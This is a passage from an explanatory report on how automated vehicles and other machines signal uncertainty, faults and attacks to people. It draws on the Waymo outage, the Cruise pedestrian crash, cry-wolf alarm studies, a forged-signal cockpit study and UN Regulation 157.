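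Waymo says it has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer of them. Both changes should help in the next power cut but may do little in an earthquake, when cars could meet blocked roads, crowds and damaged bridges while the mobile network is down. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle such a disaster. As a more general safeguard, Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take robotaxis out of service, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre.

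The incident didn't stop Waymo's expansion. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the company's updated passenger safety plan for more of California. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stopped cars could block its trolley tracks. Officials ruled that road safety was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles, though they had asked Waymo to describe how it would protect riders during a major disruption.

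### A car that misread its own collision

In the power cut, the cars detected their uncertainty, but help came late. In an earlier San Francisco incident, a robotaxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, registered no uncertainty when it should have registered a lot. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over.

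Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned:

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 seconds | The car stops |
| 1.83 seconds | The car starts moving again to pull over, dragging the pedestrian |
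| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff get live video and sound and see that the car is already moving |
| 5.8 seconds | A spinning wheel makes the software switch to a restricted mode and slow down |
| 8.8 seconds | The car comes to rest |

The car alerted its remote staff but waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again, too short a time for anyone to respond. It was following its plan for a side impact, which was to leave the traffic lane and reach a minimal risk condition. It didn't need to pull over because it was already in the lane next to the kerb, but a location error kept it from recognising this, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

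The car's sensors had recorded contrary evidence. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software stopped the car because it interpreted the wheel slip as a problem with the car's own motion. It never identified a person under the car. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

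A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state regulator, confirms the second movement and the 20 feet of dragging. NHTSA's closing document records that the faulty software had been running on 950 vehicles. Cruise told the agency that, with its updated software, the car would have stayed where it was.

Cruise also passed the warning on poorly inside the company. The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. More than 100 employees knew before that day's meetings with officials. In those meetings, Cruise relied on a video to show what had happened and didn't point out the dragging. A poor internet connection probably spoiled the video in three of them.

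### Buying time on the water

Ships show more clearly what a machine can do between an alert and a person's response, because events usually unfold more slowly. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which operators could be expected to need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simple scenarios. In another study it cites, operators did worse when supervising three vessels instead of one, and the outcome also depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond.

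Their own system makes a small, cautious movement during this interval. When a fast monitor flags the scene as unusual, the software draws several short, numbered paths over open water on the camera image. A vision-language model, a neural network that interprets pictures and text, picks one of them or keeps the vessel in place. The operator can override it with a joystick at any time, and the system never changes the planned voyage. The model is meant for hazards whose meaning matters more than their shape, such as a flag that warns of divers below.

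In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds interpreted the hazards almost as well as slower ones. In scenes with fires, the chosen paths kept the vessel further from the fire than simple geometric rules did. The researchers also ran the whole sequence once on the water and studied the operator's screen in five sessions. One run and five sessions are enough to improve a design, but far too few to measure how quickly or how well operators take over.

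### Warning people in the street

Videos of the power cut showed Waymo cars stopped in the road with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Hazard lights are a reasonable first warning to drivers behind because they are familiar and visible from a distance. But they look the same whether the car has broken down, is waiting for an answer or is about to move off, and a cyclist deciding whether to pass in front of it needs to know which.

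Some carmakers have developed turquoise lamps that light up while the automation is driving. California and Nevada approved them for Mercedes-Benz cars in 2023. The lamps don't indicate how well the automation is driving, so they would stay lit as the car with the counterfeit satellite signals drifted across the line.

Text or speech could be more specific. "Waiting for remote help" would explain the delay but wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. "This car will not move" would help, as long as the software locked the brakes until a person released them. After the Cruise collision, that message would have been false within a twentieth of a second, because the car moved again. "Pass on the left" is riskier still, because the software may be unable to interpret the junction it is directing traffic through.

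Experiments on external displays have mostly tested whether pedestrians understand that a working car will yield to them. There is little direct evidence on malfunction signals, and the results about yielding don't apply to them, because a yielding signal invites people to cross while a malfunction signal should make them keep their distance or go round. The closest evidence comes from Kwon and colleagues' robot arm, whose straining movements showed people what it was trying to do but showed less clearly why it couldn't. A useful street experiment would stop a car at a junction with hazard lights alone, with an explanation or with an instruction, then have it move off unexpectedly in some trials. It should measure how far people stay from the car, which would be more informative than their opinion of the display.

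Passengers have a better way to communicate with staff than people outside the vehicle do. Waymo's staff contact them when the software detects an interrupted trip. The company advises passengers to stay seated with their seatbelts fastened, but they may get out, which could matter a great deal if the taxi is stuck on a trolley track.

Emergency crews need to reach a person who can move the car. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a set of slides by City and County of San Francisco officials, argues that eye contact, simple gestures and conversation on the spot are much faster than the substitutes a driverless car offers. A firefighter can wave a human driver out of the way in seconds, but a request to move a driverless car may have to pass through a hotline, a remote adviser and a field crew.

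KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times during the power cut, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars, which had left the cars stuck, also delayed answers on the hotline. A California law gave companies until July 2026 to provide hotlines that connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds. A quick answer may still not clear the road, because remote staff sometimes can't move the car either, according to the city's deputy fire chief.

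### Confidence values and misbehaviour reports

Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* discusses pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the software and the remote staff handle each car separately. Cars that exchanged data could at least avoid joining the jam.

European standards already define messages for this. One type warns of a hazard, such as a stationary vehicle. Another, the collective perception message, lists objects that a vehicle's sensors have detected, so that other vehicles can react to objects their own sensors can't detect. It gives each object's position with a margin of error, which should contain the true position 95% of the time. It can also rate the quality of each detection on a scale from 0 to 15.

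The accuracy value determines how much weight a receiver should give to the data. Suppose an approaching car has a poor view of a cyclist at a dark junction and can place her only to within 1 metre. A stopped taxi reports her position to within 20 centimetres. If the errors follow a bell curve, these margins correspond to standard deviations of about 0.5 and 0.1 metres. The usual way to combine two such measurements is to weight each by one over its variance:

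weight of the taxi's report = (1/0.1²) / (1/0.1² + 1/0.5²) = 100/104, or 96%.

Now suppose the taxi's estimate of its own position is 90 centimetres off, as the drifting car's was when it touched the line. Every object it reports is then misplaced by the same amount, and the approaching car's combined estimate is off by about 87 centimetres. If the taxi had reported a margin of 2 metres, the approaching car would have given its report a weight of only 20%, and the error would have fallen to 18 centimetres. Reporting this uncertainty helps more here than adding another sensor would. But the taxi's confidence must be well calibrated, and it won't be if the taxi fails to detect that something is wrong.

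The receiver can also check the data for itself. A vehicle that reports a speed of 50 km/h while its position stays the same is sending false data, and so is one whose reported position overlaps with another vehicle's. The receiver can ignore that sender immediately. It can also send a misbehaviour report, with the suspicious messages as evidence, to a misbehaviour authority, which helps manage the digital certificates that vehicles use to sign their messages. The report does not go to the sender or its passengers.

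The authority compares reports from several vehicles, because the vehicle that sent a report may be the one with the faulty sensor. Vehicles change certificates often to avoid being tracked, so the authority may need help from other bodies to link the reports to one sender. If it concludes that the sender is unreliable, it can have the sender's certificates withdrawn. In the American design, vehicles download a list of revoked certificates and ignore messages signed with them. In the European design, the sender cannot get new certificates but can keep transmitting until its current ones run out.

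This process protects other vehicles from bad data, but it is far too slow to help with a nine-second drift. It also treats a broken receiver and a deliberate attack alike, which is sensible for nearby vehicles because they should ignore the data in either case. The people inside the faulty car, however, may not hear about the finding unless the manufacturer or operator passes it on. An attacker might also try to discredit a working car with forged reports.

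### Hand over to a person or stop?

When a driverless vehicle's software is uncertain, the vehicle can wait for a person's decision or stop on its own. The case for involving a person is strongest after an event the software wasn't built to interpret. One of the investigations Cruise commissioned accepted that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and checked before driving on. Koopman argues that the Cruise car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before it moved again.

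The argument for vehicles that can stop unaided is that remote help may come late or not at all. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if no specialist answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. Zoox's vehicles can also reach a minimal risk condition without a connection. On this view, remote staff help a trip continue, but the vehicle must never depend on them for safety.

Where the vehicle stops matters as much as whether it stops. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk in a minimal risk condition need not be minimal. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of frozen robotaxis after an earthquake, flood or fire. Smith wants the SAE definition to set a minimum standard for such a stop. He says a vehicle that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, is arguably Level 3 rather than Level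 4, because it needs a person to get it out of trouble.

The taxis in San Francisco had the disadvantages of both approaches, because they stopped in the road and depended on a person. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. But by its account, the main problem in December was slow answers, not lost connections. A time limit would address this by making the car treat a long wait for an answer as a lost connection and clear the junction if it can.

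Whether the car asks for help should also depend on how long the queue for a remote agent is. Under the rule for robots that ask for help, the car asks when p < h − c/C, where p is its own chance of being right, h is the agent's, c is the harm done by asking and C is the harm done by a mistake. For a car in a junction, c comes mostly from blocking the road. As an invented example, suppose a mistake is as bad as blocking the road for 600 minutes and the agent is right 99.9% of the time. If an answer takes ten seconds, the car should ask whenever it is less than about 99.87% sure. If an answer takes six minutes, the threshold falls to 98.9%. A car that is 99.5% sure should therefore ask when the wait is ten seconds and go ahead when it is six minutes, so a fixed threshold would be wrong in one of the two cases. The rule is only as good as the car's estimate of its own confidence.

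There is a strong argument for waiting longer after a collision, because someone may be under the car where its sensors can't see. But staying put could be wrong on a fast road or next to a fire, so a person should look before the car moves whenever there is time. According to Waymo's letter, its cars are designed to pull over after a collision "with or without" confirmation from an agent. It is unclear from the letter how the car would first make sure that nobody is trapped underneath.

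## What happens when a warning is false or forged?

A driver who pulls over because of a false alarm takes an unnecessary risk, and a robotaxi that stops for one blocks the road. Whether people should act on a warning therefore depends on what share of such warnings are true, which researchers call the positive predictive value. This share can be very low for a rare condition such as an attack, even if the detector is excellent.

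### One true alarm in a hundred

In a hypothetical example, attackers interfere with one trip in 100,000. A detector catches 99% of these attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of all other trips. Over ten million trips, it catches 99 of the 100 attacks but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, because there are so many ordinary trips. Only about 1% of its alarms are true.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. If b is the share of trips with an attack, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

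positive predictive value = hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

Dividing the share of trips with a true alarm by the share with any alarm gives 0.0000099 / (0.0000099 + 0.00099999), or 0.98%.

Detecting more attacks would hardly raise the share of alarms that are true, since detecting every attack would add only one true alarm to the 99. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise that share to 9%. For half of the alarms to be true, false alarms would have to be as rare as detected attacks, at about one in 100,000 trips, which is a hundredth of the detector's current rate.

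A driver who makes 1,000 trips a year would hear roughly one of these alarms a year, and a true one about once a century. Almost everyone who heard the alarm would hear only false ones.

Changing what a warning claims can reduce false alarms more than improving the detector. Suppose half of the 10,000 false alarms come from satellite signals that bounced off buildings and spoiled the car's position estimate. If the warning said that the position was unreliable, rather than that the car was under attack, those alarms would be correct, and the share of correct alarms would rise from 1% to about half with the same software.

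Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per trip is hard to achieve with a test that runs continuously. The residual test, with a 1% chance of a false alarm ten times a second, would raise about 360 false alarms an hour. Engineers therefore set detectors to warn only if a problem persists. If readings are independent, three excessive readings in a row occur by chance about once in 28 hours. Five in a row occur about once in 280,000 hours, which comfortably meets the target of one false alarm in 100,000 half-hour trips, or 50,000 hours. Waiting for five readings delays the warning by only half a second.

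But successive readings aren't independent. A reflection from a tall building may last three seconds and affect 30 readings in a row, so the detector has to wait longer than that to rule it out. The drifting car, which reaches its 40-centimetre threshold after four seconds, would then issue its takeover request after seven, leaving the driver two seconds instead of five.

### Do people stop responding?

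People who have heard many false alarms may respond slowly to the next one or ignore it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on this effect with 256 people. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. While doing mental arithmetic to order supplies, they had five seconds to decide whether to rework each container, and a red light marked those that might be faulty. The researchers varied how common faults were, so that between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, and told each participant the actual percentage.

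In the second half of the session, students whose alarms were true 10% of the time acted on about 16% of them. Those whose alarms were true at least 70% of the time acted on nearly all of them. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms. Most of the others acted on some alarms and ignored the rest, although they had no way to tell which were true.

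Ignoring the alarms was a sensible way to play, because students lost two points for either kind of mistake. In general, acting on an alarm is worthwhile if

positive predictive value > c/(c + L)

where c is the cost of responding to a false alarm and L is the cost of ignoring a true one. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 50%. For the attack detector, whose alarms are about 1% true, responding pays off only if ignoring an attack is at least 100 times as costly as responding needlessly.

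The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when people could check whether an alarm was true. In the second experiment, 80 students could open an image that showed for certain whether the container was faulty, but this interrupted their arithmetic for about eight seconds. Nobody ignored nearly all the alarms any more, even when 90% of them were false. Students in that group checked so diligently that they made the right decision after 98% of alarms. The group whose alarms were 90% true often acted without checking and made the right decision after 87%.

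The checks take time, however. Students whose alarms were true half the time or less completed about 61 orders per block, against 75 in the first experiment. In a third experiment, the researchers lengthened the check to about 14 seconds. People still checked, and only three of 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding another task in the fourth experiment did change how people responded. A driver with five seconds left can't make an eight-second check, so the reassuring results apply better to a remote operator whose robot has stopped.

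False alarms can also slow people's responses without making them ignore anything. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students steered a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. For one group, a voice announced all 40 gauge failures but also raised 32 false alarms. That group took 1.7 seconds on average to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.4 seconds for people whose alarm was never wrong. People with no alarm responded to the same failures in 0.9 seconds.

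The group with false alarms still accepted 93% of the true ones, so they probably checked the gauge before responding. At 130 km/h, a car would travel 46 metres in the extra 1.3 seconds they took. They also steered worse before any alarm had sounded, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) also concludes that false alarms affect how much people trust an alarm's silence to mean that nothing is wrong. Manzey and colleagues found no such effect. In a car, a driver who no longer trusts the silence will look up more often, which is inconvenient but may be safer.

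The main evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect comes from people doing their actual jobs. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed radar tracks around 497 alerts that two aircraft were getting too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts did not miss more true ones or respond to them more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

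Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) made even higher estimates in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*. They classed as unnecessary 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft flying between airports and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They judged this from how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded, so their figures may include correct alerts that needed no action.

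Both sides of this dispute are probably right about the people they studied. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar before, during and after an alert, so they can judge each alert by itself. The students who ignored most of their alarms could judge them only by the alarm's record. A fallback-ready user who is reading a book is at first more like the students, and needs to look at the road for a second or two to judge the warning more as a controller would.

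Studies of pilots also disagree about how false alarms affect other tasks. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots complied less with a traffic alert as it became more prone to false alarms, and they did better at the flying task. Colcombe's dissertation reports that more false alarms worsened performance on the other tasks. The results may differ because pilots who ignore alarms have more attention left for other tasks than pilots who check them.

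### Alarms that state their likelihood

An alarm can also indicate how likely it is to be true, for example with yellow for "possibly" and red for "almost certainly". Researchers call this a likelihood alarm. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared three versions in the chemical plant simulation, with 44 students and no way to check. All three versions raised 68 alerts for 100 containers and were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones. They differed only in how finely they divided the alerts:

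| Version | Colour of alert | Share that were true | Alerts people acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of alert | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two kinds | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three kinds | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

People acted on every red alert when red meant something specific. With graded alerts they reworked significantly fewer good containers, but the number of faulty ones they let through did not fall significantly. If people chose at random among alerts of the same colour, the table implies they acted on about 16 of the 29 true alerts with one colour, 18 with two and 20 with three. The safety gain may therefore be real but too small to detect with 44 people.

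Wiczorek and colleagues point out that the extra colour may not explain the improvement. People with three kinds of alert treated yellow almost like green, so they behaved as if they had an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold, which would be simpler to build.

*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, by Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), found that likelihood alarms raised trust, compliance with alarms and performance on both tasks, with the best results when people could also check the alerts. The option to check reduced performance on the other task only with an ordinary alarm. In Colcombe's results, however, graded alerts did not make up for the harm from a low alarm threshold.

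Grading alarms adds no evidence to what the detector already has. In the illustrative case, an accurate label for most attack alarms would read "1% likely", which would be of little use to a driver. The label becomes useful when a second source of evidence helps separate true alarms from false ones. Suppose an independent check confirms 90% of the real attacks and only 1% of the false alarms. It would confirm about 89 of the 99 true alarms and about 100 of the 10,000 false ones, so 47% of the confirmed alarms would be true. The unconfirmed alarms could stay yellow or go only into the car's records.

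### Three forged signals in the cockpit

All these false alarms were accidental, at least as far as the people hearing them knew. An attacker can choose when an alarm sounds and repeat it until people respond as the attacker wants. *A View from the Cockpit* (Matthew Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) tested how 30 airline pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 respond to such attacks. (Matthew Smith is not the Smith who wrote about Waymo's traffic jams.) Like the other studies of pilots, this one isn't evidence about cars.

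Each pilot flew alone in a simulator built from two gaming computers, with an experimenter pressing buttons on request. The pilots made a practice flight, then three flights of about half an hour, each with a different attack. They knew that the study was about cyberattacks but not which systems the attackers would target or when. All three targeted systems act on radio signals that carry no proof of who sent them.

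The ground proximity system warns pilots who are about to hit terrain. In the simulated attack, it sounded a "pull up" alarm when they were about 500 feet (150 metres) above the ground on a normal landing approach. Two thirds climbed away at once, as their training requires, and most began climbing before losing another 100 feet. Ten landed anyway, seven because they recognised the alarm as false. Five of the ten said they could ignore it because the weather was good. On the next approach, 11 of the 20 who had climbed away switched the system off and eight landed with the alarm sounding. The last pilot climbed away again and then switched it off too.

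When another aircraft gets too close, the collision avoidance system gives pilots an instruction to climb or descend, which they must follow within seconds. The simulated attacker tried to trigger ten alerts per flight by faking nearby aircraft. All but one of the pilots followed the instructions as long as the system gave them, in some cases with steep climbs and descents. On average, they received 4.5 instructions before switching the system to traffic alerts only. Eleven eventually turned it off. Six made extra manoeuvres to avoid the fake aircraft, and two flew back to the airport they had come from.

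The instrument landing system guides aircraft down a radio beam to the runway. The attack on this system raised no alarm, and every instrument read normal. A false beam led to a point about two kilometres too far along the runway's line, which kept the aircraft 107 metres too high throughout the approach. Most pilots noticed the error when they came out of the clouds and saw the runway lights, whose colours show whether an aircraft is on the right path. Twenty-six pilots abandoned the approach, on average at 930 feet (280 metres), little more than a minute from touchdown. The other four corrected their height by eye and landed.

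| Forged signal | Pilots who stopped using the system | At least some distrust | Felt the aircraft was less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground proximity alarm | 12 switched it off | 29 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Collision avoidance alerts | 11 switched it off, 15 kept only the traffic alerts | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| False landing beam | 18 landed by another method, 8 used only its sideways guidance | 23 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

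One passage in the paper implies that 18 pilots switched off the ground proximity system, but the paper's count of their actions gives 12. *Safety vs. Security* (2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that pilots switched off the attacked system in 38% of cases, which matches 23 of the 60 flights with a forged alarm.

Pilots who switched off a warning system had often thought it through. They said they had to choose between a constant distraction and a missing safeguard, and many were sure where they were relative to the terrain. One described the collision alerts as crying wolf. But a collision warning system that is off can't warn of a real aircraft either, so a forged alarm can do the most harm after it stops. Smith and colleagues note that pilots had no checklist for false collision alerts, which may be why their responses varied so much.

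The pilots grew suspicious partly because the attack was crude. Some said they get at most one collision instruction a year, so several in half an hour were obviously abnormal. A single forged instruction wouldn't give pilots that clue, and nearly all of them obeyed the first one.

No group in the study flew without an attack or received a warning about one, so the study can't show how much a warning would have helped. Every pilot met the attacks in the same order. The pilots also knew that something would go wrong, which probably made them more alert than usual. They had no co-pilot to share the work, and 26 of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by the simulator. Still, after each flight, at least 27 said they would have done the same in a real aircraft. The switch-offs are a serious finding because pilots, unlike drivers, train regularly for equipment failures.

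### A takeover request under someone else's control

An attacker could trigger a car's takeover request by making its sensors unusable. The request would then be true, since the car does need help, but it would come at a time the attacker chose. The attacker could also forge the request, and the driver, hearing the same chime, would needlessly take over from a working car.

Taking over the driving is risky for someone who has been reading. In the heartbeat experiment, drivers without the display came within 1.6 seconds of a collision on average, even though their takeover request was genuine. If an attacker sent forged requests to many cars on one stretch of motorway, many unprepared people would take the wheel at once.

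If forged requests keep coming, the driver may switch off the automation and drive by hand. This is much better than a pilot switching off collision avoidance, because a person who is already driving doesn't need takeover requests. It is more dangerous for the driver to leave the automation on and stop taking the requests seriously, because the next one may be real. Even if it isn't, a Level 3 car that gets no response may stop in its lane.

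A suppressed request is harder to deal with because the driver has nothing to become suspicious of. In the illustrative case, only one in ten million trips without an alarm involves an attack, so drivers are nearly always right to assume that no alarm means no attack. The false landing beam misled even expert pilots, who followed it almost to the runway before the lights outside revealed the error. A fallback-ready user could miss such a cue because they are allowed not to look outside.

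### Protecting the warning

Authenticated messages are the most direct defence against forged and altered requests inside the car. The sending computer and the display share a secret key. The sender uses the key to calculate a short tag from the message and a running counter, and the display repeats the calculation. The tags don't match if someone has changed the message, and the counter is out of date if someone replays an old one. With a 32-bit tag, a blind guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right.

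Tags, like the signatures on messages between vehicles, can't reveal that a sensor has been fed a false signal. They also fail if an attacker has taken over the sending computer, because its false messages then carry valid tags. Some signals can't carry a tag at all, such as the radar echoes from the ground that the ground proximity system uses to measure height.

Tags don't stop an attacker from blocking a message either. To detect that, engineers can have the car's monitor send an authenticated "all well" message at regular intervals and have the display raise an alarm when the messages stop. With ten messages a second and an alarm after three missing in a row, the display would alert the driver within about a third of a second. If the network loses one message in 1,000 at random, this would cause a false alarm about once in 28,000 hours. The method can't help if the monitor itself fails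 to detect a problem.

After their ransomware experiment, Payre and colleagues proposed a separate indicator, which gives the driver something to trust when the main screen is under attack. It works only if the attacker can't reach both, so it needs its own computer and wiring, and preferably its own sensors. The designer also has to decide what happens when the indicator and the screen disagree. If either can trigger a takeover request, an attacker who controls one can cause a false request but needs control of both to suppress a true one. If both have to agree, an attacker can suppress a true request by controlling just one. When the driver isn't watching the road, a missed request is usually worse than a false one, which is a reason to let either trigger it. This causes more accidental false alarms, since each indicator adds its own.

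In the cockpit, pilots mostly recognised false signals by checking a second source. They could tell from the runway lights that the landing beam was false and from the clear view outside that the terrain alarm was false, and some doubted the collision alerts because air traffic control couldn't see the other aircraft. All three checks would be weaker at night in fog or in busy airspace, as several pilots said. A driver can check a warning by looking through the windscreen, which shows straight away whether the car is in its lane but not whether the brakes will work. Software can compare sources faster than a person can, and can do so before sounding the alarm.

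A default action that is safe whether the alarm is true or false also helps. For example, climbing away from the runway avoids the ground if a terrain alarm is real. If the alarm is forged, the airline loses some time and fuel, which Smith and colleagues estimate at about $77 for the climb in a Boeing 737 plus $139 for another approach. Pilots can therefore climb at once and work out later whether the alarm was real. But an aircraft low on fuel can't do this often, the steep climb may lead towards other traffic, and an attacker who knows the procedure can count on pilots to follow it.

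The cost rule shows how to choose such an action for a car. Suppose looking up and holding the wheel is a thousandth as bad as ignoring a real attack, and stopping on the hard shoulder is a fiftieth as bad. Looking up is then worthwhile if more than about 0.1% of alarms are true, and stopping if more than about 2% are. An attack alarm with a 1% chance of being true justifies looking up but not stopping. If the independent check confirms the alarm and raises that chance to 47%, stopping is justified too. These ratios are invented, but the order of actions seems right for most plausible values. The car would first ask for attention, and would ask for something drastic only with better evidence or less time.

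Limiting repeated requests would reduce what an attacker can gain. For example, after three unexplained requests in one trip, the car could properly hand control to the driver and keep the automation off until someone has inspected the car. This would be a minor inconvenience for the driver, who could still drive manually. But a robotaxi has no driver to take over, so the same rule would leave it parked. An attacker who could trigger the rule in hundreds of robotaxis would cause a blockage like the one in San Francisco during the power cut.

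### Should a warning name the attack?

Smith and colleagues argue that diagnosis is the main difficulty for people under attack. The pilots in their study spent a lot of time working out what was wrong because the signs resembled faults but didn't match any exactly. Eight pilots recognised that only the vertical part of the landing beam was wrong and kept using the sideways part. Eleven couldn't locate the problem and switched from the landing system to satellite or radar guidance.

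But the eight had worked out which signal to distrust, which they could also have done if a transmitter had broken down. Smith and colleagues write that crews should handle faults and attacks in much the same way, though they also want to prepare pilots for attacks and be open about how likely attacks are. Some of the pilots warned that such training could teach people to ignore systems that are nearly always right. An attack warning that is false 99 times out of 100 might teach drivers to do the same.

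The word "attack" carries some information that "fault" doesn't. A fault in the satellite receiver is no reason to suspect the cameras, but an attacker who has reached one system may have reached others. An attack may also resume after it seems to have stopped. Both are reasons to leave the automation off for the rest of the trip, but a warning can include that request without the driver needing to understand why.

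Whether naming an attack helps the attacker depends on who can see the message. Fewer people can see a dashboard message than a robot's visible reaction to a manipulated poster, but anyone can buy the same model of car and test in private what triggers the message. Leaving the word "attack" off the screen therefore gives little protection against a patient attacker. It is more useful to leave out the details, because a message that named the failed check would show the attacker which check to work on next.

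The car could send those details to the manufacturer's security staff and show the driver only what to do and which function is affected, such as "Take the wheel. Steering unreliable." If investigators later confirm an attack, the manufacturer can tell the owner then, when there is time to explain what it means.

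## What do laws and standards require the machine to report?

A takeover request such as "Take the wheel. Steering unreliable" tells the driver what to do and why. In the European Union, Britain, Japan and many other places that apply UN vehicle regulations, the law already specifies much of what the car must show and when, so carmakers can't design these requests however they like. The rules for robots are looser.

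A rule on warnings must specify which condition the machine has to detect, who must be told and how soon. For attacks on vehicles, the law requires almost nothing except reports to authorities afterward.

### Ten seconds to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 cars that keep their lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. It calls a takeover request a "transition demand". A United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, not including the United States.

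The car must check itself continuously for failures and for any loss of sensor range. It must also watch the driver, for signs such as blinking or head movements. The condition it detects determines when the takeover request has to start:

| What the car detects | When the takeover request must start |
|---|---|
| A planned event, such as a motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop by itself before the event |
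| An unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings | On detection |
| A failure that keeps the system from meeting the regulation | Immediately on detection |
| A driver who has left the seat for more than a second or unbuckled the seatbelt | On detection |
| A driver who shows too few signs of being available | After a separate warning that lasts at most 15 seconds |

The request for the driver to take over must include a visual signal showing hands and a steering wheel, along with a sound, a vibration or both. The car must also switch off any film or game on its own screens. Within four seconds, the request must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration or a short jolt of the brakes. If the driver still hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, turning on its hazard lights and braking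 to a stop. It should brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and another 160 metres while braking, so it must ask the driver to take over at least 520 metres before an exit.

These times suit a problem that leaves the car able to drive. In the heartbeat experiment, the takeover request came seven seconds before the car would have reached a stationary vehicle, but a car approved under Regulation 157 must be able to stop for such an obstacle by itself. During the takeover request, the system must keep driving, and it may slow down but normally must not stop.

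The drifting car can't keep driving safely. Its request starts four seconds into the drift and escalates by the eighth second, and the wheels touch the line at the ninth. The ordinary minimal risk manoeuvre can't begin until the 14th second, when the wheels would be half a metre over the line. The regulation lets a car start the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, but a single sensor's failure counts as severe only if something else also makes driving unsafe, so a satellite receiver fed false signals might not qualify.

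Regulation 157 separately requires the car not to cross lane markings unintentionally, so the manufacturer couldn't defend the drift by pointing out that the request came on time. But the deadlines for warning the driver all run from the moment the car detects a failure, so an undetected fault triggers no deadline. The car has to look for failures "at all times", yet the main text sets no limit in seconds on how long it may take to find one.

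### Fog, doubt and the status light

Regulation 157 mainly requires a car to drive differently when its sensing degrades. The manufacturer must show how the car detects conditions that shorten its sensor range and how it compensates, for example by slowing down or handing control to the driver. A car needs a sensor range of 150 metres to travel at 130 km/h and 90 metres to travel at 100 km/h. In the thickest fog of the heartbeat experiment, visibility was 91 metres and the simulated car was travelling at 113 km/h. In that fog, an approved car whose sensors reached no further than a person could see would have to slow to about 100 km/h or ask the driver to take over, but it wouldn't have to explain why it was slowing.

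The main text of this regulation does not require an uncertainty display. The light showing that the system is active must stay constant during normal operation and change only when a takeover request starts. A carmaker could display uncertainty elsewhere, as a heartbeat or a row of bars, but this would not count toward compliance.

The United Nations regulation's only requirement about attacks is that they must not impair the system, and it refers to Regulation 155 for proof. If the car detected an attack that kept it from meeting the requirements, this would presumably count as a failure, so the driver would get a takeover request and a visual failure signal. The manufacturer may add explanatory text to the request, so a message that names the attack is allowed but not required. Leaving it optional seems reasonable for the first few seconds, because truck drivers did well with a plain instruction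 to pull over and many attack alarms would be false.

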